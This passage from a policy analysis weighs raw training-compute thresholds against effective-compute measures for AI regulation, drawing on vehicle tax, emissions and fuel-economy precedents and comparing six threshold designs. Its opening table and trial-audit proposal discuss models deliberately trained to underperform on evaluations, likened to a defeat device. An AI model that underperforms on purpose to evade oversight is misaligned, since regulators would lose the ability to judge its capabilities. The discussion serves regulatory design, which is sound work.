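| False records or deliberate underperformance | About 2 times before the two estimates look inconsistent | 10 times, for a 7-point drop on WinoGrande |
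| Distillation | Up to about 10 times | Little or none, because testers measure the student |
| Model expansion | 1.25 to 4.2 times | Little or none |
| More computation per answer | About 100 times | None if testers allow long answers |

The figure of 2 for false records assumes that the developer falsifies only one of the two estimates. If it falsifies both, it could exceed that figure until a cloud company's records or a whistleblower exposed the falsification.

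The raw count is clearly harder to falsify than effective compute. Auditors have several independent traces of a training run, whereas deliberate underperformance by a model may leave no trace outside the company. But a large company has little reason to forge its records when legal methods such as distillation can lower the count by more. The raw count's advantage in an audit therefore probably matters less than its defenders suggest, at least for developers willing to use distillation.

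### A trial audit

An experiment could show whether raw FLOP or effective compute is easier to check. A research institute would train ten models with about 10^23 operations each, on a few hundred chips, and keep complete records. A separate team would play the developer and file a report on each model. For half the models, it would cheat by altering the chip logs and token counts, training the model to score lower, or both. The team would choose how much to understate each figure, by a factor of 1.5 to 10.

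One group of auditors would check the raw counts from the records, and another would measure effective compute from the models and a public baseline. Neither group would know which reports were false. The institute would record the smallest understatement each group reliably caught, how many honest reports the group wrongly rejected, how long the group took, and which secrets the group had to see. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the ten models would cost about $700,000 in chips, and baseline runs up to 10^24 operations would cost slightly more.

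Runs this small would not test cloud records or whistleblowers, so the results would understate how well a raw count can be checked. If the first group still caught every twofold understatement while the second missed fivefold ones even with access to the parameters, legislators should not let a developer's duties depend on a measured multiplier alone. If the second group could recover the honest multiplier to within about 25 percent, the main practical objection to effective compute would be much weaker.

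## Input and performance measures in vehicle and emissions rules

A trial audit would show what inspectors can catch, but not how an industry changes its products over decades to suit the measure a law uses. Cars and power plants offer some evidence on that, because their regulators also had to choose between an input that is easy to count and a measure of what that input produces.

### The British tax on cylinder bore

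From January 1921 the owner of a car in Britain paid a yearly duty of £1 per horsepower, with a minimum of £6, as a minister recalled much later in Hansard's *Road Fund Licence*. (Hansard is the official record of Parliament.) Officials did not put engines on a test bench. They used a formula that engineers already knew, which a trade magazine had explained to a reader in Commercial Motor's *Answers to Queries*:

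horsepower = D² × n / 2.5

Here D is the bore, the internal diameter of each cylinder in inches, and n is the number of cylinders. A four-cylinder engine with a 5-inch bore is rated at 5² × 4 / 2.5, or 40 horsepower.

The formula omits the stroke, the distance each piston travels. This was reasonable at first. An engine's power depends on the pressure on its pistons, their area and their speed. The formula assumed a piston speed of 1,000 feet per minute, according to a 1920 article in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. If all engines had the same pressure and piston speed, power would depend only on piston area, which anyone could calculate from the bore.

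In a debate recorded in Hansard (1947), Sir Peter Bennett, an MP whose companies supplied parts to the car makers, described how the tax changed engine design. Early engines had a bore of about 4 inches and a stroke of 4.5, and turned at about 1,800 revolutions a minute. Because the tax counted only the bore, designers made it smaller and recovered the power by lengthening the stroke, raising the compression and running the engine at up to 3,000 revolutions a minute. At that speed, a piston with a 4.5-inch stroke travels 2,250 feet per minute, more than twice what the formula assumed.

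Two hypothetical four-cylinder engines each have a capacity of about 85 cubic inches. The first has a bore and stroke of 3 inches and is rated at 14.4 horsepower. The second has a bore of 2.5 inches and a stroke of 4.32 inches and is rated at 10 horsepower. By the 1940s the duty had risen to 25 shillings for each horsepower or part of one, so the first car's owner would pay £18 15s a year and the second's £12 10s. At the same engine speed, the two would produce similar power, but the pistons in the narrower engine would travel 44 percent further on each stroke.

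Makers also designed engines to fall just below the steps in the tax scale. Bennett mentioned an 11.9-horsepower engine that its maker had kept under 12. Christopher Shawcross, the MP who opened the debate, compared the system to a set of pigeonholes and said manufacturers built far too many models to fit them. He blamed the system for cars that were expensive to make and unsuitable for export. Bennett defended the small cars and thought the skills behind them had helped British aircraft designers. Both men wanted the tax changed, but said motoring in Britain was expensive for other reasons too. The formula explains the narrow bores better than it explains the other effects.

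Owners of wide-bore cars had complained long before. In Hansard's *Motor Car Taxation Horse Power Rating*, an MP asked for relief for cars such as Fords, which were taxed heavily relative to the power they developed. The minister declined because a departmental committee had strongly advised keeping the formula.

The *Finance (No. 2) Act 1945* (1945) taxed new cars on the cubic capacity of their cylinders instead of the bore, which removed the reward for a narrow engine but still taxed large engines more. In April 1947, less than four months after that duty took effect, Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, remarked that many manufacturers wanted a different system. In July he proposed a flat £10 a year for all cars first registered since the start of 1947, "to divorce design from taxation" (Hansard, 1947). Older cars kept the horsepower rate, so the owners of two similar post-war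 cars could pay £10 and £25 or more, depending on when the cars were registered. A legislature that switched from raw to effective compute would also have to decide whether to keep models already on sale under the old measure.

A limit on training compute leaves out some sources of capability, such as distillation and longer answers, just as the tax on bore left out stroke. Counting the operations used to train the teacher model would resemble the change from bore to capacity. It would stop developers from moving compute out of the count, but it would not adjust for a better training recipe, just as capacity did not adjust for a faster engine. Dalton could replace the whole measure with a flat duty because he needed only revenue, but a safety regulator who wants to single out the strongest models still needs a measure.

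### Pollution per unit of fuel and per unit of electricity

Power plants that burn coal, oil or gas emit nitrogen oxides, which damage lungs and contribute to acid rain. For years the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited these emissions per unit of heat in the fuel. Under such a limit, an inefficient plant is allowed to emit more than an efficient one for the same electricity, because it burns more fuel.

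EPA's *Revision of Standards of Performance for Nitrogen Oxide Emissions* (1998) changed the unit for newly built plants to 1.6 pounds per megawatt-hour of electricity. Existing plants that come under the rule after a major modification have a limit of 0.15 pounds per million British thermal units (MMBtu) of fuel. The two figures are related by the plant's heat rate, the fuel energy it needs for each megawatt-hour:

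pounds per megawatt-hour = pounds per MMBtu × heat rate

The table applies both limits to three invented plants.

| Plant | Heat rate (MMBtu per MWh) | Pounds per MMBtu | Pounds per MWh | Limit of 0.15 per MMBtu | Limit of 1.6 per MWh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficient | 9.0 | 0.17 | 1.53 | Fails | Passes |
| Ordinary | 10.25 | 0.15 | 1.54 | Passes | Passes |
| Wasteful | 11.5 | 0.15 | 1.73 | Passes | Fails |

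The formula, like the one for effective compute, multiplies a raw figure by an efficiency. The EPA's first attempt ran into the same difficulty because it relied on an assumed efficiency. Its 1997 proposal converted 0.15 pounds per MMBtu to 1.35 pounds per megawatt-hour, using a heat rate of 9,000 British thermal units per kilowatt-hour. Most of those who commented on this heat rate objected, and several named units that needed 10,000 to 11,000. The agency collected data from four more modern boilers, relaxed the figure to 1.6 and had operators measure the electricity directly, so compliance no longer depended on an estimated conversion.

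To measure output, the EPA had to decide how much to count the steam that some plants sell to factories alongside electricity. It considered crediting only the share of the steam's energy that the plant could have turned into electricity, at most 38 percent, and it considered crediting all of it. It chose 50 percent. For example, a plant might produce 100 megawatt-hours of electricity and steam containing another 100, and emit 230 pounds of nitrogen oxides. Its rate would be 1.67 pounds per megawatt-hour with a 38 percent credit, which fails the standard, and 1.53 with a 50 percent credit, which passes. The agency said that other ways of valuing the steam deserved consideration and asked for more comments.

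The EPA also gave up on net output, the electricity left after a plant has run its own pumps and fans. Net output gives plants more reason to save energy internally, but commenters pointed out that hundreds of motors draw on the supply, and a single meter at the gate cannot show which of several boilers produced the electricity. The agency used gross output instead because operators could measure it.

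There is less evidence of how firms responded here than in the British case. The EPA forecast that the revised limits would cut emissions from new utility boilers by about 25,800 tons a year, but that forecast reflects stricter limits as well as the new unit, and it did not change when the agency revised the output figure. The agency evidently thought the format worked well enough to extend, because it later proposed an output-based limit for sulphur dioxide too.

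A power plant that burns less fuel can meet its emissions limit more easily, so its owner wants the regulator to know about every efficiency improvement. An AI developer under an effective-compute threshold has the opposite incentive, because it gains by having its efficiency look low. The EPA's success in getting plant operators to measure output therefore doesn't show that AI developers would measure their efficiency multipliers honestly.

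### Easier targets for heavier cars

Fuel-economy standards in the largest car markets vary the target with a car's size or weight. Large cars can't go as far on a litre of fuel as small ones, so a single target would be much harder for some makers to meet than for others. Since about 2012, the United States has set its targets by footprint, the area of the rectangle between the tyres. Japan has long used weight.

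Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, write the general rule as

e ≥ σ(a) + κ

where e is the car's fuel economy, a is the attribute that adjusts the target (such as weight), σ is the adjustment and κ is a constant. When σ falls as a rises, a maker can comply by improving e or by increasing a.

In Japan σ was a step function of weight. Under the standard with a target year of 2010, a car between 1,270 and 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, and one at 1,520 kilograms or a little above had a target of 10.5. A maker whose car weighed 1,510 kilograms could add 10 kilograms and face a target 19 percent lower. Adding another 10 kilograms would not lower the target further, so a maker adding weight to get a lower target would stop at 1,520 kilograms.

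Ito and Sallee looked for that pattern in government data on every new model sold from 2001 to 2013, about 1,200 to 1,700 configurations a year. They sorted the cars into 10-kilogram groups, fitted a smooth curve to the groups away from the steps, and used it to estimate how many cars would have been at each step without the rule. In the data for 2001 to 2008, about 285 more cars weighed 1,520 kilograms than the curve predicted, 3.75 times the expected number. They estimated that the makers had added about 115 kilograms to each of the extra cars. When Japan introduced new standards in 2009 with the steps in different places, the clusters moved to the new steps, which is hard to explain except by the rule.

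Ito and Sallee estimate that makers increased the weight of 10 percent of Japanese vehicles, by 110 kilograms on average. The estimate counts each configuration once, however many cars the maker sold. It also assumes that every car at a step came from the band just below it, so it would miss a car that moved up two bands. They put the cost at roughly $1 billion a year, mostly from the danger heavier cars pose to other people in accidents, and call this a back-of-the-envelope figure. These numbers come from the working paper. The peer-reviewed version, *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee 2018), also finds that weight rose in response to the regulation.

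The 2009 standard had narrower bands, most of them 110 or 120 kilograms wide instead of 250, and smaller drops between them. At most steps the estimated weight gain fell to between 50 and 70 kilograms. Some of that fall comes from the method, which assumes that cars move up only from the next band down and so limits the estimated gain to the width of that band. Cars still clustered clearly at most of the new steps, with up to four times the expected number.

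In Ito and Sallee's simulations, a weight-based standard cost less in total than a flat one if companies could not trade credits, because it spread the burden more evenly. A flat standard with trading did better than either, since the companies that could improve most cheaply would make more of the improvements and nobody would gain by adding weight. Their theory also implies that the slope should be gentler if makers can easily change the attribute. American and Japanese officials fitted the slope to the cars already on sale, which would be ideal only if no maker changed the attribute in response.

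Something similar could happen to an AI rule with a fixed adjustment for each technique. Suppose a law multiplied a model's operation count by ten if more than half of its training text came from a stronger model. Developers would have a good reason to stop at 49 percent, and a regulator might see models clustered there. A multiplier that rose gradually with the share of such text would remove the reason to stop at a particular figure, but would still reward developers for reporting a smaller share. Calculating the multiplier from test results would avoid this kind of distortion, but the result would depend on how firms behave when they are tested.

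### Laboratory tests and the road

European car makers had decades of practice at that. Until 2017 a new model had to pass a laboratory test in which a car ran on rollers in a warm room for about 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration. The test measured the pollution itself, in milligrams per kilometre, so it avoided the weaknesses of a bore formula. Between 2000 and 2014 the EU cut its nitrogen oxide limit for diesel cars from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometre. Cars met the limits in the laboratory, but their emissions on the road fell far less. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre reported in 2011 that the diesel cars they had tested on the road with portable instruments emitted several times the limit.

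Much of this gap arose without secret software. Makers tuned their engines for the temperatures and speeds of the test. Some cars also reduced their exhaust treatment in cold weather, which the makers said was necessary to protect the engine. EU law allowed exceptions for engine protection, so regulators and courts argued for years over which of these practices were legal.

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing a defeat device, software that switches emission controls on for a test and weakens them at other times, in about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States. The software recognised the test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. A test on rollers is easy to detect because the wheels turn while the driver hardly steers. On the road, emissions of nitrogen oxides were up to 40 times the American standard. Volkswagen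 later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving two Volkswagens with portable emissions-measuring equipment. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a fix, but California's officials retested them and found little improvement. The company admitted what it had done only after the regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

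The EU had already been working on a road test, and from September 2017 it required one for new types of car. A driver takes the car through town, on rural roads and on a motorway for 90 to 120 minutes with portable instruments on board. The EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre, because portable instruments are less precise and makers wanted time to adapt. It reduced the factor to 1.5 for new types from 2020 and has tightened it since. The road test restricts temperature, altitude and driving style, so a maker can still design for those limits, but it covers much more ordinary driving than the 20-minute test did.

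### Where the comparison holds

British makers narrowed their cylinders, Japanese makers added weight and Volkswagen wrote software for the test. Firms adapted to each measure, so a legislature that replaces the operation count because developers can get round it should expect them to get round the replacement too.

Some of these adaptations were easier for outsiders to see than others. Anyone could measure a narrow cylinder or weigh a car, and the makers had broken no law. Nobody could detect Volkswagen's software without testing cars outside the laboratory, and the company sold the cars for years before regulators found the software. The legal ways of lowering an operation count resemble the narrow cylinder, and a model trained to underperform resembles Volkswagen's software.

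Firms also respond in proportion to what they stand to save. British owners paid the horsepower duty every year, so a lower rating was a lasting selling point, and a Japanese maker that added 10 kilograms to a car could avoid an expensive engine change. If crossing an AI threshold leads only to a notification and some tests, a developer has little reason to redesign a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars. Heavier duties would give it a stronger reason. This partly supports Heim and Koessler's view that a crude measure should trigger only light duties.

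### Where it fails

The remedy in Europe worked because nitrogen oxides can be measured in a physical unit. A milligram is the same in a laboratory and on the road, and instruments that disagree can be checked against a gas of known composition. Regulators could therefore debate how far road results might exceed laboratory ones and settle on a factor. AI capability has no such unit, and the choice of baseline model family alone can change a multiplier by more than the EU's first allowance of 2.1.

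There is also no agreed test for AI models. The EU took years to settle the route, weather conditions and instruments for its road test, but everyone accepted that the aim was to measure exhaust emissions in normal use. For an AI model, normal use may be the wrong thing to measure, because a regulator worried about catastrophic misuse wants to know what a skilled and hostile user could get from the model, and ordinary use may never show that.

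Cars also change little after sale. An engine wears and its emissions may rise, whereas a language model can gain new abilities after release when someone writes better software around it.

Outsiders could catch Volkswagen because they could get its cars without its help. They can likewise get a model whose developer publishes the parameters, and they have some access to one sold through an online service, but they can't get one that a company keeps for its own use.

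The vehicle and power-plant rules also offer little guidance on when a rule should take effect. Regulators test a car when it is finished and about to go on sale, and a prototype in a locked factory does little harm. A partly trained model may already be worth stealing, so it is useful that a planned operation count is available before training starts. Cylinder bore had no such advantage, because the British government could have tested finished engines instead.

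## Designs that combine the measures

A developer knows its planned operation count before training, but only tests of the finished model show what it can do. Several laws and proposals therefore start from a count and add something to correct it. They combine the measures in six ways:

1. An EU-style presumption. Above 10^25 operations the law presumes that a model belongs in the strict category. The developer may argue that it doesn't, and officials may add models from below the count.
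2. A count with a money condition. The heaviest duties require both a count above 10^26 and a large revenue, and officials review the definitions regularly.
3. A published index. The threshold falls each year by a factor that an agency sets.
4. A frontier-relative count. The threshold is a tenth of the largest known training run.
5. A two-stage trigger. The count decides who reports to the regulator, and a performance test decides who has the heavier duties.
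6. A count with compulsory review. Officials must examine any model below the count that performs unusually well.

Only the EU presumption and the money condition are law.

### Four models under the six designs

Suppose four developers release general-purpose models in late 2026. A new run of 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest known, sets the frontier. An efficient model matches its capability with 8 × 10^24 operations. A distilled model, which learned from another company's model, took 10^24 operations and is as good as the best models of a year earlier. An older-method model took 3 × 10^25 operations and is only as good as the best models of 2024.

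Each model is its developer's only large one, and the company behind the new training run earns $2 billion a year. The index starts at 10^25 operations in 2024 and falls by a factor of three each year. The performance test and the compulsory review both check whether a model is at least as good as last year's leading models.

| Design and threshold | Efficient model, 8 × 10^24 | Older-method model, 3 × 10^25 | Distilled model, 10^24 | New run, 5 × 10^26 |
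| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU presumption, 10^25 | Only if the Commission designates it | Covered unless the developer rebuts | Only if the Commission designates it | Covered |
| Money condition, 10^26 and $500 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Index, 1.1 × 10^24 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Tenth of the largest run, 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
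| Two stages, reports above 5 × 10^24 | Heavier duties after the test | Reports only | Not covered | Heavier duties after the test |
| Compulsory review, 10^25 | Covered after a review | Covered | Covered after a review | Covered |

All six designs cover the new run, so a legislature that cares only about the largest models can choose the simplest one. Four designs leave out the distilled model, which is the hardest case, and the other two cover it only if officials act.

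Some of these results depend on the numbers chosen. If the indexed threshold fell sixfold a year, it would be 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP and would cover the distilled model too. If the two-stage trigger set its reporting threshold at 10^25 FLOP, the efficient model would never reach the test.

### The EU presumption

The European Commission's *Article 51* contains both the presumption and the power to designate models. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer may present its objections "with its notification", which can fall due before training begins. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that these objections must rest on the model's capabilities. A developer that must notify before training has to make that case without a model to test.

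Erben and colleagues recognise the difficulty and suggest that developers could compare the planned model with existing ones. The developer of the older-method model might cite the largest Llama 3.1 model. But that model is also above the compute threshold, so the comparison helps only if the Commission agrees that it is no longer near the frontier. Article 52(2) also allows such objections only "exceptionally", so a developer would be unwise to rely on one succeeding.

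The European Commission can designate a model below the training compute threshold on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision, including the model's size, benchmark results and access to tools. The Commission's preliminary view is that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models behind AI agents.

The Commission may also amend Annex XIII by delegated act, so it could add an efficiency multiplier to the criteria without a new law. As one criterion among several, the multiplier would need much less precision than a threshold in effective compute.

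So far the Commission has made little visible use of these powers. The 60-member scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In late August the Commission asked companies about their safety and security measures, and by 11 October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission didn't name the companies, and a request does not mean that a company broke the law. Neither account mentions a designation or a successful rebuttal.

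The design gives developers above the compute threshold good certainty, though the possibility of rebuttal leaves some doubt. Developers below the threshold have less certainty because a designation may arrive after release. The developer of an efficient model might then have to set up risk assessments and security for a model that customers already use and thieves could already have copied.

Auditing is no harder than under a plain FLOP count until the Commission considers designating a model, when it needs evidence of the model's capabilities. Developers also gain less from distilling a model to get below 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can designate the student model. How much this deters them depends on how likely they think designation is, and they can only guess because there are no known cases.

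The main weakness of designation is the workload. Each designation is a separate decision on several criteria, and the developer may request a reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal. Ten designated models could produce twenty requests a year, although each request must contain new reasons. Article 52(5) limits this right to designated models, so a developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold and whose rebuttal failed does not have it, even if the model is far behind the frontier two years later.

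### Counts with a money condition

Under California's SB 53, most obligations apply only to developers that exceed both the training FLOP threshold and $500 million in revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*. Developers that exceed only the FLOP threshold have lighter duties.

In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed an earlier version of the law that added a revenue condition of $100 million to the definition of a covered developer, so a company below it would have had no duties as a developer. If the company behind the new run earned $80 million and paid for its training with investors' money, the July version would have exempted it, while the enacted law gives it the lighter duties. If the company earned $300 million, it would have had the full duties under the July version but has only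 the lighter ones under the enacted law.

The condition is easy to check from a company's accounts, and counting affiliates stops a group from avoiding it by splitting itself up. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two figures, so a developer can work out whether it is covered in all three states at once. This design does best of the six on certainty, audit and workload.

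A trigger that requires developers to meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold tracks capability poorly. The revenue test can only remove developers that the compute threshold has already covered, so it cannot add those whose efficient or distilled models fall below that threshold. The distillation clause that legislators dropped from New York's RAISE Act had a cost floor of $5 million.

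At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. The distilled model in the table cost about $700,000, so even that clause would not have covered it. The clause also covers less each year, because a model needs twice as many operations to reach $5 million whenever prices halve. A clause without a cost floor would have covered the distilled model, along with a great many small and harmless ones.

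### California's first review

SB 53 leaves updating to the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that these also cover the definition of a large frontier developer, so the department could suggest a different revenue figure. The first recommendations are not due until 1 January 2027, so it is too early to judge how well the review clause works.

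The July 2025 bill would have let the Attorney General change the definition by regulation, but not to add poorer developers or developers well behind the frontier. If he concluded that such developers could create substantial catastrophic risk, he would have had to send the Legislature a proposal. He might therefore have been able to cover a "well-resourced" developer that matched the frontier at low cost, but clearly not a startup that built its model by distillation.

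This was a sensible way to protect small companies from a regulator's sudden change of mind, but it also left the regulator unable to close the gap most likely to grow. The enacted law goes further in the same direction, because the department can only advise.

### A published index

A legislature could write the decline of the threshold into the law:

T(t) = T₀ / g^(t − t₀)

The threshold starts at T₀ in year t₀ and is divided each year by g, an efficiency factor that an agency sets. If T₀ is 10^25 FLOP in 2024 and g is 3, the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^24 in 2025, 1.1 × 10^24 in 2026 and 3.7 × 10^23 in 2027.

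The closest published proposal, which Pistillo and colleagues discuss, would fix a threshold in the effective compute of a particular year. The index replaces each developer's own multiplier with a shared one. If g is 3, every developer's legal multiplier in 2026 is 9, regardless of how good its recipe is. Nobody has to test a model or reveal a recipe, and auditors check the same records as under a raw FLOP count.

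Developers' certainty about whether a training run is covered depends on how the law handles dates. If the threshold falls threefold each year, it drops about 9 percent a month and more than 40 percent over a six-month run, so a developer could start a run below the threshold and finish above it. The law should therefore set one figure for each calendar year and apply it to every run that starts in that year.

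Developers would then have an incentive to start training early. A run of 7 × 10^23 operations would be exempt if it began in December 2026 but covered if it began in January 2027. A developer might also present new training as the continuation of a run that began under a higher threshold. Legislators could limit this by dating a model from its last large stretch of training, but they would have to define "large".

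Errors in g compound. If the agency uses 3 and methods actually improve sixfold a year, the threshold will be twice as high as it should be after one year, four times as high after two and eight times as high after three. Estimates of g range from about 2.5 to 60 a year, so an agency could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It could correct the threshold every two years by testing which recent training runs match a reference model from the starting year. That would take much less work than measuring every developer's multiplier.

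No single developer can change its own figure, so attempts to game the rule would focus on the choice of the factor g. Companies just under the threshold would argue for a low factor and safety groups for a high one, and both could cite published estimates.

The index suits rules aimed at a fixed level of capability, because it only lowers the threshold. In time it would cover more weak models than the agency could handle. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^23 after about four years if it fell threefold a year, and after about two and a half if it fell sixfold. A legislature could set a floor, but models that reached the same capability with less compute would then escape the rules again.

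### A tenth of the largest run

Erben and colleagues describe a dynamic threshold that an agency would set one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. They warn that developers would find it hard to plan, leading companies could time their disclosures to move the threshold, and the rule might miss models that reach the frontier with less compute. For example, it would miss the efficient model in the table, at 8 × 10^24 operations against a threshold of 5 × 10^25.

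A company could not exempt the largest model, which is the rule's main target, by exaggerating or concealing its largest run. Exaggerating the run raises the threshold, but the run is always ten times the threshold, so it remains covered. The higher threshold could exempt the company's smaller models and those of its rivals. Concealing the run keeps the threshold low, so smaller competitors have duties they would otherwise have escaped.

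One unusually large run could still raise the threshold enough to exempt every other model. If the five largest runs used 5, 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and a company then announced one of 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26. The four smaller models would drop out, and so would the one at exactly 5 × 10^26 if the law covers only models above the threshold. If the rule used a tenth of the median of the five largest runs, the threshold would rise only from 2.5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25, and all five original models would still be covered.

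As another remedy, Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the general growth of frontier training compute instead of the largest single run. This would also make later thresholds easier to predict. The law would then need a growth rate, and errors in that rate would compound, as they do for g in the index. However, estimates of this rate differ much less, ranging from about four- to fivefold a year.

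An agency that set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would need to know that run's size. Outside estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. If the agency used confidential reports, anyone could multiply the published threshold by ten and learn the size of the run. Rounding the threshold, or basing it on the median of several runs, would hide most of this information.

The rule would give an agency a fairly steady number of models to supervise, about 15 new ones a year on Kumar and Manning's forecast, but it would not cover followers at all. The distilled model is as good as last year's leaders, yet its training used only a fiftieth of the operations needed to fall under the rule.

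### A count for reporting and a test for the heavier duties

A legislature could use the training FLOP count as a first filter and model performance as a second. Every developer above a fairly low count would file a notice and give the regulator access to the model. Only those whose models also reached a stated performance level would have to do full risk assessments, pay for outside audits and write mitigation plans.

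This differs from California's law, where revenue separates the light duties from the heavy ones, and from tiers based on compute alone. Pistillo and colleagues mention a proposed American statute, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. It would require developers of lower-compute models to register them and run benchmarks, and developers of higher-compute models to have a safety plan and a permit before training.

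Because filing a notice takes little work, the threshold for the operation count can be low. In the table it is 5 × 10^24, half the EU's figure and low enough to cover the efficient model. Under the test, the efficient model then goes on to the heavier duties, while the older-method model, trained with almost four times as many operations, only has to file the notice. No other design in the table classifies both models correctly without a separate decision by officials.

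The notices could be timed to stages of the model's development. Erben and colleagues propose an initial notice once the developer has decided how much compute to use, a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is final. They place the first notice three to four weeks before training in one passage and one to three weeks in another, so the exact date needs more thought. The model would be tested at the second notice and retested at the last, since post-training can change the result.

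Security duties would still have to start with the notice, as Heim and Koessler propose, and end if the model did badly on the test. That would be expensive for the developer using older methods, who would be protecting a mediocre model for several months.

A developer therefore knows from the start that it must report, but learns only after training whether the heavier duties apply. It could reduce this uncertainty by running its own small-scale trials against the reference model.

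The design is open to deliberate underperformance, like any performance test. But retesting is easier than under a stand-alone test, because the regulator already has a list of models and access to each. The law can also make the heavier duties the default, so that a developer who delays or obstructs the test stays under them.

By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, about 32 new models will pass 10^25 operations in 2026, and more will pass 5 × 10^24. If each test occupied three people for a month, testing those 32 models alone would keep eight people busy all year. The Commission or California could afford eight people, though finding people with the skills may be harder than paying them.

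The distilled model escapes the rules because its developer never files a notice. Lowering the threshold to just under 10^24 FLOP would cover it, but the regulator would also have to test and then dismiss many other models.

### Compulsory review of strong models below the count

Erben and colleagues would investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, mainly to catch false reports. The same check could also help determine which models the rules cover. An agency would publish a performance mark, such as the score of last year's leading models. If a model below the compute threshold reached that mark, the agency would have to open a review and decide within a fixed time, say 60 days, whether the full duties apply.

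The agency could start from public test scores, without knowing how many operations the model took to train, and would ask the developer for details only after opening a review. That makes the check workable for the distilled model, whose developer has no duty to report anything.

The threshold also saves the agency from deciding each week which models to review, and it lets developers know when to expect a letter. Developers well below the threshold can ignore the rule. Those near it would not know whether the duties applied to them until the review ended, and they might already be selling the model by then. A transitional period of a few months would make this fairer, but it would leave a strong model without the duties for that long.

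A developer could try to avoid notice by publishing no scores, but outsiders would soon test any model they could buy or download. A model used only in-house would go unnoticed, because there would be no public scores or customer complaints to reveal it. For such models, this design does no better than a plain FLOP count.

The review workload depends on whether the agency raises the mark over time. If the mark stays at the level of 2025's leading models, more small models will reach it every year, and review will gradually become the main way models come under the law. If the agency raises the mark as the frontier advances, the number of reviews should stay modest, but the distilled model in the table would be exempt by about 2027.

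The EU could adopt much of this without new legislation. The Commission can already designate models, and it could announce that it will open an assessment whenever a model passes a published threshold. The scientific panel could use the same threshold for its alerts. American states would need new legislation, since none of the three state laws lets an agency add an individual model.

### Review powers that officials leave unused

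Most of these designs depend on later action, which officials often don't take. Executive Order 14110 set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations and told the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions as needed. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024. The interim threshold was still in place when President Trump revoked the order four months later.

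The EU has a stronger duty to amend its threshold but also has not done so yet, partly because Article 51(3) requires an amendment only "when necessary" and sets no date. Once the Commission adopts an amendment, Article 97 gives the Parliament and the Council three months to object, which they can extend to six. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it grows by about 40 percent in three months and doubles in six.

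An agency also has reasons to leave a compute threshold unchanged. Lowering it annoys companies that become subject to the law, and raising it annoys people who worry about safety, while no particular group objects to keeping it. Designating a single model below the threshold is even harder than changing the threshold, because the developer can ask why the Commission chose its model and not a competitor's.

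Fixed review dates help somewhat. In a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval. All the agencies said periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time. California sets a yearly date for review, but if the Legislature ignores the department's recommendations, the threshold stays at 10^26.

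A law can set what happens when nobody acts. The July 2025 version of SB 53 kept the threshold at 10^26 operations until the Attorney General adopted a regulation, so inaction preserved the old number. A legislature could instead have the recommended figure take effect on 1 July each year unless legislators voted against it, or have the index continue at last year's g if the agency failed to publish a new one. For compulsory reviews, the full duties could apply on day 61 if the agency had not decided.

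If the threshold changed automatically, a bad estimate would become law without anyone having looked at it closely. A cap on annual changes would limit the damage. With a cap of a factor of three, for example, a mistaken recommendation could move the threshold from 10^26 only as far as about 3.3 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26 before the next review.
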